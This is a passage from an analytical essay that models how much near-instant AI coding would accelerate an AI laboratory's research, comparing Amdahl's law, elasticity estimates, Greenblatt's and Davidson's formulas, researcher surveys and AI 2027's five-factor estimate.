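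Proportional effort can still be very small, though. In Liang's model, the person steps in whenever the chance that everything so far is correct would fall below 80%. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that means a check every 22 steps, or about 45 checks in a project of 1,000 steps. At 99.9%, it means a check every 223 steps, or four in the whole project. The size of the bracket limits the speedup. Liang notes that the novel fraction plays the same role as 1 − *f* in Amdahl's law, so the model amounts to the σ = 0 row of the table with a different way of arriving at the share.

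Some of the assumptions fit research badly. Liang treats decisions as roughly independent, but in research one choice often settles many others. Once the team decides to remove near-copies, most of what the program has to do follows. Liang accepts that this could cut the effort of specifying a project by a large constant factor. Anthropic found in its study of coding sessions that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which also suggests that the effort per decision isn't fixed. The assumption that a person must inspect the output is weak for code with good tests, but much stronger for judging whether a gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger.

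Liang also assumes that people know what they want at the start. In exploratory research they often find out from the results, which keeps them involved and strengthens the conclusion. The conclusion would be weaker if agents learned during a task, which the model assumes they don't. If novelty then fell in proportion to the time spent, the effort of specifying a project would grow only with the logarithm of its size. Liang considers this the most likely way for the result to fail.

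Liang also applies the model to AI research, arguing that tuning and code optimisation can be automated, but that new architectures depend on a chain of insights in which each follows from the last, so adding agents won't shorten it. The equation doesn't imply such a chain. Several people can make independent decisions at once, and Liang's extension of the model to teams lets them do so. The chain may well exist, but it needs separate evidence. Most of the evidence in the paper concerns ordinary programming with the tools of 2024 and 2025.

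### Choosing the elasticity

The published values of σ come from work on related questions, so none of them establishes σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Other growth models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how well capital and labour replace each other in whole economies. At 0.61, the example laboratory would have an uplift of 4.0 and a ceiling of 5.9. Jones and Tonetti, who model the automation of the US economy, also put σ below 1 and find that the resulting "weak links" make growth accelerate remarkably slowly.

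*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points to a lower value of σ. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. Interactive coding agents raised the number of lines of code developers changed by 741%, their pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 65% and their software releases by only 20%. The study models software production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with new human effort. A σ of about 0.25 at each stage best fits the pattern for autocomplete, the earliest of the tools.

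The 0.25 should be used cautiously in Kwa's formula, because Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move the hours they save on coding to other work. When σ = 0, there is no gain if effort is fixed, because the extra code waits for review, but if researchers can move their hours, Amdahl's law applies and the gain can be up to 2. If 0.25 were the right elasticity between implementation and direction-setting, the laboratory's uplift would be 2.4.

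A blog post about the study, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), applies Amdahl's law to the results instead. It compares the rise in commits (saved bundles of changes) with the rise in releases and finds that the share of work sped up is close to 35% for all three generations of tools, which would cap the gain in releases at 1.53 times. This consistency depends on where the speedup is measured. Using lines of code instead of commits would give a share of only 13% for autocomplete.

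A laboratory without its own data can reasonably use 0.5 as a middle value. It lies between the software estimate and those in most of the growth models, and gives an uplift of 3.3. Using 0 and 0.7 as the low and high values gives a range of uplifts from about 2 to 5.

A laboratory with data can check its choice of σ against how its researchers spend their time, because each value predicts a different division of their working week.

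| Elasticity σ | Coding hours in a 40-hour week | Code output compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 18 times |
| 0.7 | 8 | 40 times |
| 1 | 20 | 100 times |

A forecaster who assumed σ = 1 would expect coding to fill half the week, as it always had. If time records showed 3.6 hours instead, the assumption would be wrong and the uplift would be 3.3 rather than 10. To calculate σ directly, divide coding hours by other hours, both before and after automation, and let *R* be the second ratio divided by the first. Then

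σ = 1 + ln *R* / ln *g*.

If coding fell from 20 hours to 8, *R* would be 0.25 and σ would be 0.7. Kwa uses similar reasoning to infer from Anthropic's code output that σ is at least 0.5.

This check only works if researchers divide their time well, and Kwa lists several reasons why they may not, including convenience, company policy and the fun of coding with agents. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 but researchers keep coding 20 hours a week. Their code output rises a hundredfold, their other work stays the same, and their uplift is 1.98. Someone using the time records would infer σ = 1 and an uplift of 10, about five times the true figure.

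A trial could expose the mistake. If some teams cut their coding from 20 hours a week to 10 and spent the other 10 choosing and interpreting experiments, their output would fall by about 13% if σ really were 1, but rise by nearly 50% if it were 0.5.

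## Adding the computing power that experiments need

Near-instant coding makes researchers at the example laboratory 1.98 to 10 times as productive, with a middle estimate of 3.3, but they still share the same processors.

Suppose the laboratory has 20 teams, each team launches one small training run a week, and the machines can finish only 20 runs a week. With an uplift of 3.3, the teams have 66 runs ready each week, but the machines still finish 20. If the other 46 just waited in a queue, software would improve no faster than before. The teams could instead cut each run to 30% of its old size so that all 66 fit, or launch only the 20 that look most promising. But smaller runs give less reliable answers, and picking the best 20 depends on human judgment, which has not improved. R&D uplift should therefore be above 1 but well below 3.3.

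In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in coding also matter less as a project runs short of compute for experiments. Tadepalli models only labour, but warns that a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress and leaves the role of compute to later research.

### Greenblatt's rule

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed a simple way to get from researcher uplift to R&D uplift. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a survey about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview:

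R&D uplift = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Both inputs are multiples of what the company had before. The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose researchers worked twice as fast with twice as much compute should make progress twice as fast, at least until discoveries got harder to find. Compute is fixed at the example laboratory, so the second factor is 1 and R&D uplift is researcher uplift to the power 0.55.

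Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute making up the rest. The table gives the laboratory's R&D uplift for all three labour exponents. The last column converts the uplift for the middle exponent into the overall pace of AI progress, assuming software accounts for half of that progress.

| Researcher uplift | R&D uplift, labour exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 | Overall pace (exponent 0.55) |
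|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

A hundredfold gain in coding would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.9 and overall AI progress by about 1.5. Greenblatt's overall figure would be slightly higher, at 1.6, because he attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. Even an unlimited gain in coding would add little, because at the middle elasticity researcher uplift cannot exceed 4, which corresponds to an R&D uplift of 2.1.

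Kwa calculates from the same rule that researcher uplift has to reach about 3.5 to double software progress. A company could therefore have researchers who are more than twice as productive and still report, as Anthropic does, that AI has less than doubled its pace.

The formula takes labour speed, or serial uplift, as its input. If the agents' help is instead equivalent to having four times as many researchers, the square-root rule from earlier converts that to a speed of 2. R&D uplift is then 1.5, compared with 2.1 for a speed of 4. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The laboratory's researcher uplift, which the formula uses, is within that range, though its coding uplift is well outside it.

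Companies' research spending provides a rough check on the exponents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a company divides its budget as efficiently as possible, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute is the rest, 1% more compute adds two thirds of a percent to research effort, and 1% more researchers adds one third. Under the square-root rule, a 1% gain in speed is worth about 2% more researchers, so it also adds about two thirds of a percent. Speed and compute therefore have equal exponents, which become 0.5 each when rescaled to add up to 1, close to Greenblatt's. This check is reliable only if companies guess accurately what a processor or a researcher is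 worth to them.

Compute is also growing, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. Under the rule, that speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the laboratory's gain of 1.9 from near-instant coding equals the gain from about 16 months of ordinary compute growth. If experiment compute grew eightfold while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but the company's R&D uplift would be only 2 because that measure doesn't count the extra compute.

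### Whether there is a ceiling

Greenblatt's rule has no upper limit. With enough labour, research could go as fast as anyone liked on today's machines, which seems wrong to people who think that a new idea in AI eventually needs a real test. Tom Davidson examines their objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the same kind of average that the previous section applied to code and other work. If labour rises by a factor *L* and compute stays the same, the pace of software progress rises by

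[0.5 + 0.5*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The two halves give compute and labour equal weight. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so a company with unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence would improve its software at most 32 times as fast as today. The limit is 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 and 2 at ρ = −1.

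Researchers at Epoch AI had used ρ = −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. This gives a ceiling of about 6, which Davidson thinks is implausibly low. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, design them much better and stop the hopeless ones early, while workers in a washing-machine factory have no clear equivalent. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

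Several of his other arguments are about how far the manufacturing figures can be extrapolated. The figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while full automation of research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They compare numbers of workers, so they don't measure what smarter workers would add. They also mostly cover short periods, and over longer periods firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

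The argument about smarter workers doesn't apply to the example laboratory, where AI only codes and human taste stays the same. Reorganisation would also take longer there, because people would have to work out which kinds of research to favour now that coding takes almost no human effort. The AI Futures Project expects companies with abundant labour to shift towards research that needs less compute, though its model doesn't include this shift.

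Davidson also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough, and that those experiments grow along with the runs. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of compute over the past decade, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

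Greenblatt's more basic objection is that the formula treats labour and compute alike. If unlimited labour can speed up research only 32-fold, so can unlimited compute. Yet compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, according to the 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Suppose the formula with ρ = −0.2 had been right in 2012, and that labour has since grown a hundredfold and compute ten-million-fold. Doubling the number of processors would now speed up research by only 6%, while doubling labour would speed it up by 87%, so companies would have little reason to buy more processors.

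Despite this objection, the ceiling still holds if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. One commenter on the essay doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models or training from human feedback on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, however many experiments they ran. The essay's author replies that plenty of older discoveries, such as the Transformer, still work in much larger models. A company could also aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The author estimates that a bit over four years of algorithmic progress would make up for training with a thousandth of the compute, so aiming smaller might be worthwhile if research at that scale went many times faster.

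I expect this dispute to matter a great deal for full automation, where labour might grow a thousandfold or more, but much less for automating coding alone.

 The table applies Davidson's formula to the laboratory's four possible researcher uplifts.

| Researcher uplift | No ceiling (ρ = 0) | Ceiling of 32 (ρ = −0.2) | Ceiling of about 6 (ρ = −0.4) | Ceiling of 2 (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
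| 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

At the middle uplift of 3.3, R&D uplift is 1.8 with no ceiling, 1.7 with a ceiling of 6, and 1.5 with the lowest ceiling. The ceilings have little effect because a company needs far more labour to get near them. At ρ = −0.2, reaching half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times as much labour. Davidson forecasts a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, but that forecast is for AI that does all of the research.

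### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity between compute and labour at AI companies directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy much more compute per researcher. If the company spends its money efficiently,

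ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

The slope of the line through the data is therefore the elasticity σ. When compute gets cheaper, a company spends more on compute per researcher if σ is above 1 and less if σ is below 1.

Companies bought far more compute per researcher as it got cheaper, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58. This suggests that labour is a good substitute for compute, and that fast coders wouldn't have to wait long for more compute.

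But the companies may have bought the extra compute because their models had grown, so that a useful experiment needed more of it. Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. In the regression, this change amounts to adding training compute as a control. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

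The two versions disagree because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper compared with a researcher's wage, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. One would expect this when the price falls if compute is a good substitute for researchers, but when the price rises it suggests that nothing else can replace compute.

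Random error can't explain the gap. Even with the larger error estimates, which allow for guesswork in the data, the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for experiments, although four companies are too few to make such ranges reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first version were right. The change is therefore evidence against the first version, but the second could also be wrong.

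The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate depends on whether staff numbers followed prices, and the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence for the model. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite a split of 90% of R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Their 90% includes any training that didn't directly shape a released model, but even allowing for that difference in definitions, a ratio of one to three is hard to reconcile with nine to one.

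Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt's rule, together with the square-root rule, predicts answers of about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 times. If the managers' answer for both were well above the product of the other two, labour and compute would be stronger complements than the rule assumes.

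### What researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls that asked researchers how much ten times as much compute would speed up their own work. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was a factor of 1.2 to 2, probably near the top of that range. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18. The Slack group also said that with a tenth of the compute they would work at 60% of their current speed.

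A researcher who works ten times as fast on the same machines has a tenth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, because work at leading companies needs more compute than the respondents' did, and extended the estimate to 22% for a thirtyfold cut in compute. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast would then make progress 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Greenblatt's rule gives a similar figure, 6.5, but the agreement depends on lowering the 60% to 40%. The unadjusted 60% implies a labour exponent of 0.78 and would raise the laboratory's R&D uplift from 1.9 to 2.5.

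Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees considered a more extreme case, in which a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but worked 30 times as fast, while its compute kept growing as usual. They then estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take.

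| Researcher | Estimates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

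Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average answer at about 5, calculated on a logarithmic scale. That figure is for overall progress. If software accounts for half of the total, it implies an R&D uplift of about 9. Under the square-root rule, thirty copies at 30 times the speed amount to a labour speed of roughly 160. For that speed, Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.2 gives an R&D uplift of about 7. Greenblatt's rule gives 16 or 17, though 160 is well outside the range it was intended for. The interview-based estimate of 9 falls between the two, but five answers ranging from 1.5 to 20 are too few and too varied to show which rule is better.

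The interviews give an upper limit on the speedup from coding alone, because the imagined copies also choose experiments and interpret results. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so a laboratory with near-instant coding could run many more of them with little computing power. Large experiments would gain less, and some methods work only at large scale. One researcher mentioned that training from human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3.

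### Slow corporations

People often find it hard to imagine researchers who work 50 times as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* instead uses a thought experiment about much slower ones. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of compute, 10 million years of running time on Nvidia's H100 processors.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
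| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Today's mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year feels to them like 50. The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If cutting labour that much slows progress tenfold, a similar increase should speed it up at least tenfold, unless today's researchers happen to work at exactly the speed where extra labour stops helping. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

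One commenter objects that SlowCorp would fail for a different reason. It has 625,000 processors per researcher and too little time for a normal training run, but current methods were developed for a very different balance of people and machines. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have automated its searches and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This is a good objection, and it makes the factor of ten hard to rely on.

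The example laboratory allows a less extreme version of the same test. Its researchers do 3.3 years' work in a year, on one year's compute. The matching slow company would have the usual staff and a normal year's compute, but only about three and a half months to use it. Under Greenblatt's rule, such a company would make 52% of a normal year's progress. Someone who thinks it would make 80%, because progress depends mostly on compute, should expect the laboratory's R&D uplift to be about 1.25, while someone who thinks it would make only 40% should expect 2.5. This version is easier to judge than the original because research managers have some experience of projects with plenty of compute and too little time.

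### Limits to working in parallel

More processors would shorten the queue, but they wouldn't remove all of the waiting. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how much research can usefully go on at any one time. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. To avoid such duplication, researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them, and their tools for doing so improve only gradually. In standard growth models, by contrast, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

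Trammell mainly discusses full automation, where better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If the tools for coordinating these researchers improve as fast as their numbers grow, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, progress accelerates less or stops accelerating. This loop is much weaker when only coding is automated, because better algorithms don't increase the number of people who can choose directions.

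Coordination still matters for the coders. The laboratory's coding uplift of 100 assumes that each agent works 100 times as fast. If the laboratory instead had 100 times as many coders at human speed, the square-root rule would give a coding uplift of 10, a researcher uplift of 2.3 and an R&D uplift of 1.6 rather than 1.9. If Trammell is right that beyond some point additional agents would only duplicate each other's work, even the square-root rule is too generous for very large numbers of agents. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

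Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and each run contains calculations that must happen in order. For the team with the duplicate web pages, testing one idea used to take eight working days, including two and a half for coding and three for training runs. With near-instant coding it takes about five and a half, so the team can work through a series of ideas that each depend on the last 1.45 times as fast. Buying more processors lets the team test other ideas at the same time, but it doesn't shorten the series unless the runs can be split across more machines. Even if the human thinking also took no time, the three days of training would limit the speedup to 2.7 times.

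## Estimating what near-free engineering can buy

With coding 100 times faster and no extra processors, Greenblatt's rule gives the example laboratory an R&D uplift of about 1.9. AI 2027 gives a figure of 5 for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this in April 2025, also assuming that coding would become about 100 times faster while experiments and human thinking stayed slow. They listed ways a company could use almost unlimited engineering to learn more from the same processors, guessed a range for each, and multiplied the ranges together, rather than using a formula like Greenblatt's.

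### The five factors

The laboratory's machines finish 20 small training runs a week. For a fivefold speedup, its researchers would have to learn as much from a week on those machines as they used to learn from 100 runs.

The largest factor, 1.5 to 3, comes from moving all the compute to the best project. Companies normally spread compute over several projects, because a single team would leave machines idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team whose share of the compute rose from 20% to 100% would go only about 1.5 times as fast today, but about five times as fast with a superhuman coder, since it could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished. Suppose a laboratory splits its compute equally among five projects, and researchers learn twice as much from a run on the best one as from an average run. Moving all the compute to that project for a few weeks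 would double what they learn.

Running smaller experiments gives another factor of 1.2 to 2. When engineering is nearly free, it's worth writing a lot of code to save a little compute. The team with the duplicate web pages could test its filter on a series of tiny models and extrapolate the trend. If half of the laboratory's compute goes to experiments that would work just as well at a quarter of the size, shrinking them cuts total compute use to 62.5% of what it was, a 1.6-fold gain. The laboratory could also do more research that needs little compute, such as building scaffolds, the programs around a model that break a task into steps and give it tools. But some methods only work at large scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other.

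The range for reducing waste is also 1.2 to 2. At leading companies, even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. AI coders could check every program before launch, stop a run as soon as its outcome was clear and use the processors more fully. If bugs ruin 4 of the laboratory's 20 weekly runs, preventing those bugs raises useful runs from 16 to 20, a 1.25-fold gain. If early stopping then saves a fifth of the compute, the combined gain is about 1.56-fold.

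Forethought's interviewees gave estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments that ranged from 5% to fivefold. Large runs lose little time to bugs because researchers usually try the code at a smaller scale first, but reinforcement learning has more bugs than most areas. Some interviewees also counted it as a bug when a researcher runs an experiment and then realises that the question was misguided, which better coding wouldn't prevent.

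Richer experiments give a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The team could test its page filter together with a second change, such as a new order for the training data. Four runs cover every combination of the two changes, so the team can compare two models with the filter to two without it. It can use the same four models to test the new order. Testing each change separately, with two models on each side, would take eight runs. The combined design needs more code and is harder to interpret if the changes affect each other.

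The last factor, 0.8 to 1, accounts for losses from the blind spots that copies of one AI system share. If the system wrongly assumed that every language puts spaces between words, its filter might treat unrelated Chinese pages as near-copies, and a second copy reviewing the code could miss the mistake. A human colleague might catch it if asked to review the code.

| Factor | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
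| All compute to the best project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | 1.9 to 18 | 5.8 |

Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high ends, the usual choice for quantities that are multiplied together. The midpoints' product matches the published estimate of 5.8.

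The published 90% range is 3.4 to 10, much narrower than 1.9 to 18. Almost exactly the published range results from treating each factor's range as a 90% interval and assuming the five errors are independent, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the same two people guessed all five ranges. If they were too optimistic about one factor, they were probably too optimistic about the others, and the true range is wider. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that their overall uncertainty is larger than the calculation suggests.

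They settled on 5, which they describe as "just a guess", after considering what the list leaves out. The number could be higher because a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build richer training environments, which improve models directly. But there may be bottlenecks they hadn't thought of, and human thinking and planning might become the limit sooner than they expected. Another reason for a lower number is that the same method gave an implausibly high answer for a superhuman AI researcher.

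### Saving compute instead of hours

At a coding uplift of 100, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 5 only if coding was about 81% of the work to begin with. At the example laboratory it was 50%, which gives a speedup of 1.98. The speedup stays below 5 even if extra code can replace some human thought. Under Greenblatt's rule, an R&D uplift of 5 requires researchers to be about 19 times as productive, and the highest estimate for the laboratory is 10.

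Amdahl's law measures how many of the researchers' hours automation saves. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how much more the researchers could learn from each hour on processors that were already busy. In their calculation, faster coding is valuable mainly because the company can use the extra engineering to save compute. The first four factors together give a 6.5-fold gain from the same machines.

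Human time still limits these savings. Automation gives the laboratory's researchers almost 40 hours a week for choosing and interpreting experiments, up from 20. Smaller experiments and less waste would produce about 2.4 times as many results, so researchers would have slightly less time for each one than before. The rest of the speedup has to come from learning more from each result, which depends mostly on moving compute to the best project.

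That factor looks too high for the example laboratory. Testing one idea used to take the duplicate-pages team eight working days, three of them for training runs. With five times as many processors, and runs that finished five times sooner, the test would have taken 5.6 days, a speedup of 1.4. That is close to the 1.5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for today. With near-instant coding, the same extra processors would cut the time from 5.5 days to 3.1, a speedup of 1.8, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect about 5. The speedup is smaller because the team still spends two and a half days thinking. To do much better, it would have to plan the next experiment while the current one was running, or think less about each.

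Forethought's interviewees disagreed even more about allocating resources than about bugs. One thought better allocation would speed up a whole project by 5%, and another that it could do so by a factor of 10 to 100. A sceptic pointed out that companies already work hard to use their processors well. If the laboratory gained nothing from concentrating its compute, the other four factors would give an R&D uplift of 2.8.

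The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model instead includes experiment compute as an explicit input. The group has also become less optimistic about how much AI will speed up research before full automation. Part of that change came from fixing a bug in how the older model interpolated speedups between 2025 and the superhuman coder. The fix doesn't affect the fivefold estimate.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

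Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast. They replied by imagining an AI that was superb at choosing experiments but no help in implementing them. Even if implementation were half of the work, better choices could more than double the pace of research, because each experiment would be more useful.

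The reply is sound, but it describes the opposite of a superhuman coder, which is excellent at implementation and leaves most of the choices to people. Anyone defending the fivefold figure has to rely on the savings in compute instead.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on LessWrong, objected that progress isn't simply the product of two factors. Building better models also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety and much else, and a company can't work around every bottleneck. The essay noted that Amdahl's law often matters in practice at speedups as small as twofold, while AI 2027's later milestones involve speedups of up to 2,000-fold. In the comments, its author gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and little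 help with the last 10. Those 10 still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

Greenblatt answered that the later milestones leave no such activities. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the whole job at least as well as the best humans. If it were only as good as people at the last 10 activities but 30 times as fast, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. He compared this with pure mathematics, which also involves many kinds of task. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, should make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. He thinks the important limit on fully automated AI research is compute, and that anyone arguing against very large speedups has to address it directly.

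The essay's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, largely accepted this and withdrew the objection for milestones defined that broadly. But it added that such capable systems might take longer to build, and that very large speedups might still be limited by shortages of compute, real-world data or human experts.

Those replies are about full automation, and much less of the argument applies to automating coding alone. Greenblatt interpreted the superhuman coder as better than every research engineer at every engineering task, so a difficult data pipeline couldn't hold research back. Choosing questions and interpreting results could still hold it back, because they fall outside the definition. He agreed that the variety of tasks matters at this milestone, but doubted that it would change the final answer much. The essay's author had made a similar point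 that many very fast AI systems might be worth little if they choose experiments badly, and people would still have to choose the experiments. At the example laboratory, the part that AI doesn't speed up is half of the work instead of 1%, so Amdahl's law limits the gain from saved hours to a factor of 2 instead of 100.

Lifland made a reply that does apply when machines do only the coding. He said the published answer addressed a simpler objection, one that ignored a company's ability to change which tasks it does. A company could, for example, run smaller experiments or move into research that needs little compute. Such changes can raise R&D uplift above 2 even if humans choose all the directions, but neither side had measured how far.

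### Signs of double counting

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each gain stays the same size once the others are in place. Suppose 6 of the laboratory's 20 weekly runs test hopeless ideas. Stopping them halfway would save 3 runs' worth of compute, a gain of 1.18, while never launching them would save 6, a gain of 1.43. Multiplying the two gives 1.68, but the real gain is 1.43, because runs that are never launched leave nothing for early stopping to save. AI 2027's list may contain this mistake, because better prioritisation and early stopping both save compute on the least useful runs. A company could check for it by recording how many processor-hours each factor saves, and on which runs.

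Some of the coder's factors also reappear in a later estimate. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the coder's speedup of 5 by seven further factors, including better research taste, and got 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high and chose 25, relying mostly on surveys. Four of the seven factors (prioritisation, smaller experiments, less waste and richer experiments) are further rounds of gains already in the coder's list. Kokotajlo and Lifland meant them as additional gains, but at their midpoints the four multiply to about 12, and without them 417 would fall to 34. Repeating these four could therefore account for most of the excess, which would make the 417 weaker evidence against the original five factors than it first appears.

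A third sign is that someone's estimates of the separate gains multiply to much more than their direct estimate of the overall gain. Forethought asked its interviewees how much a company staffed by fast AI copies would gain from each of four factors: bug-free experiments, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that these estimates multiplied to an average of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct estimates. Three of the five researchers gave numbers for all four factors.

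| Researcher | Four factors multiplied | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | 400 to 20,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 3 to 10 |

Researcher 3 accounts for much of the gap, and researcher 5's factors multiply to less than the direct estimate. The direct answers also covered overall AI progress, and they imply an R&D uplift of about 9, which is closer to 14. The interviews show that multiplying factors can go badly wrong, but not that it always gives too high a number.

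Some other signs are easier to check:

- The calculation applies a gain in one part of a project to the whole. Most of the interviewees' factors covered only the experiments. If the duplicate-pages team's training runs finished twice as fast, its original eight-day test would take six and a half days, a speedup of 1.2 rather than 2.
- The factors exceed what is physically available. A project that already has 20% of the compute can get at most five times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland's two lists each allow a gain of up to 3 from prioritisation, which makes 9 in total.
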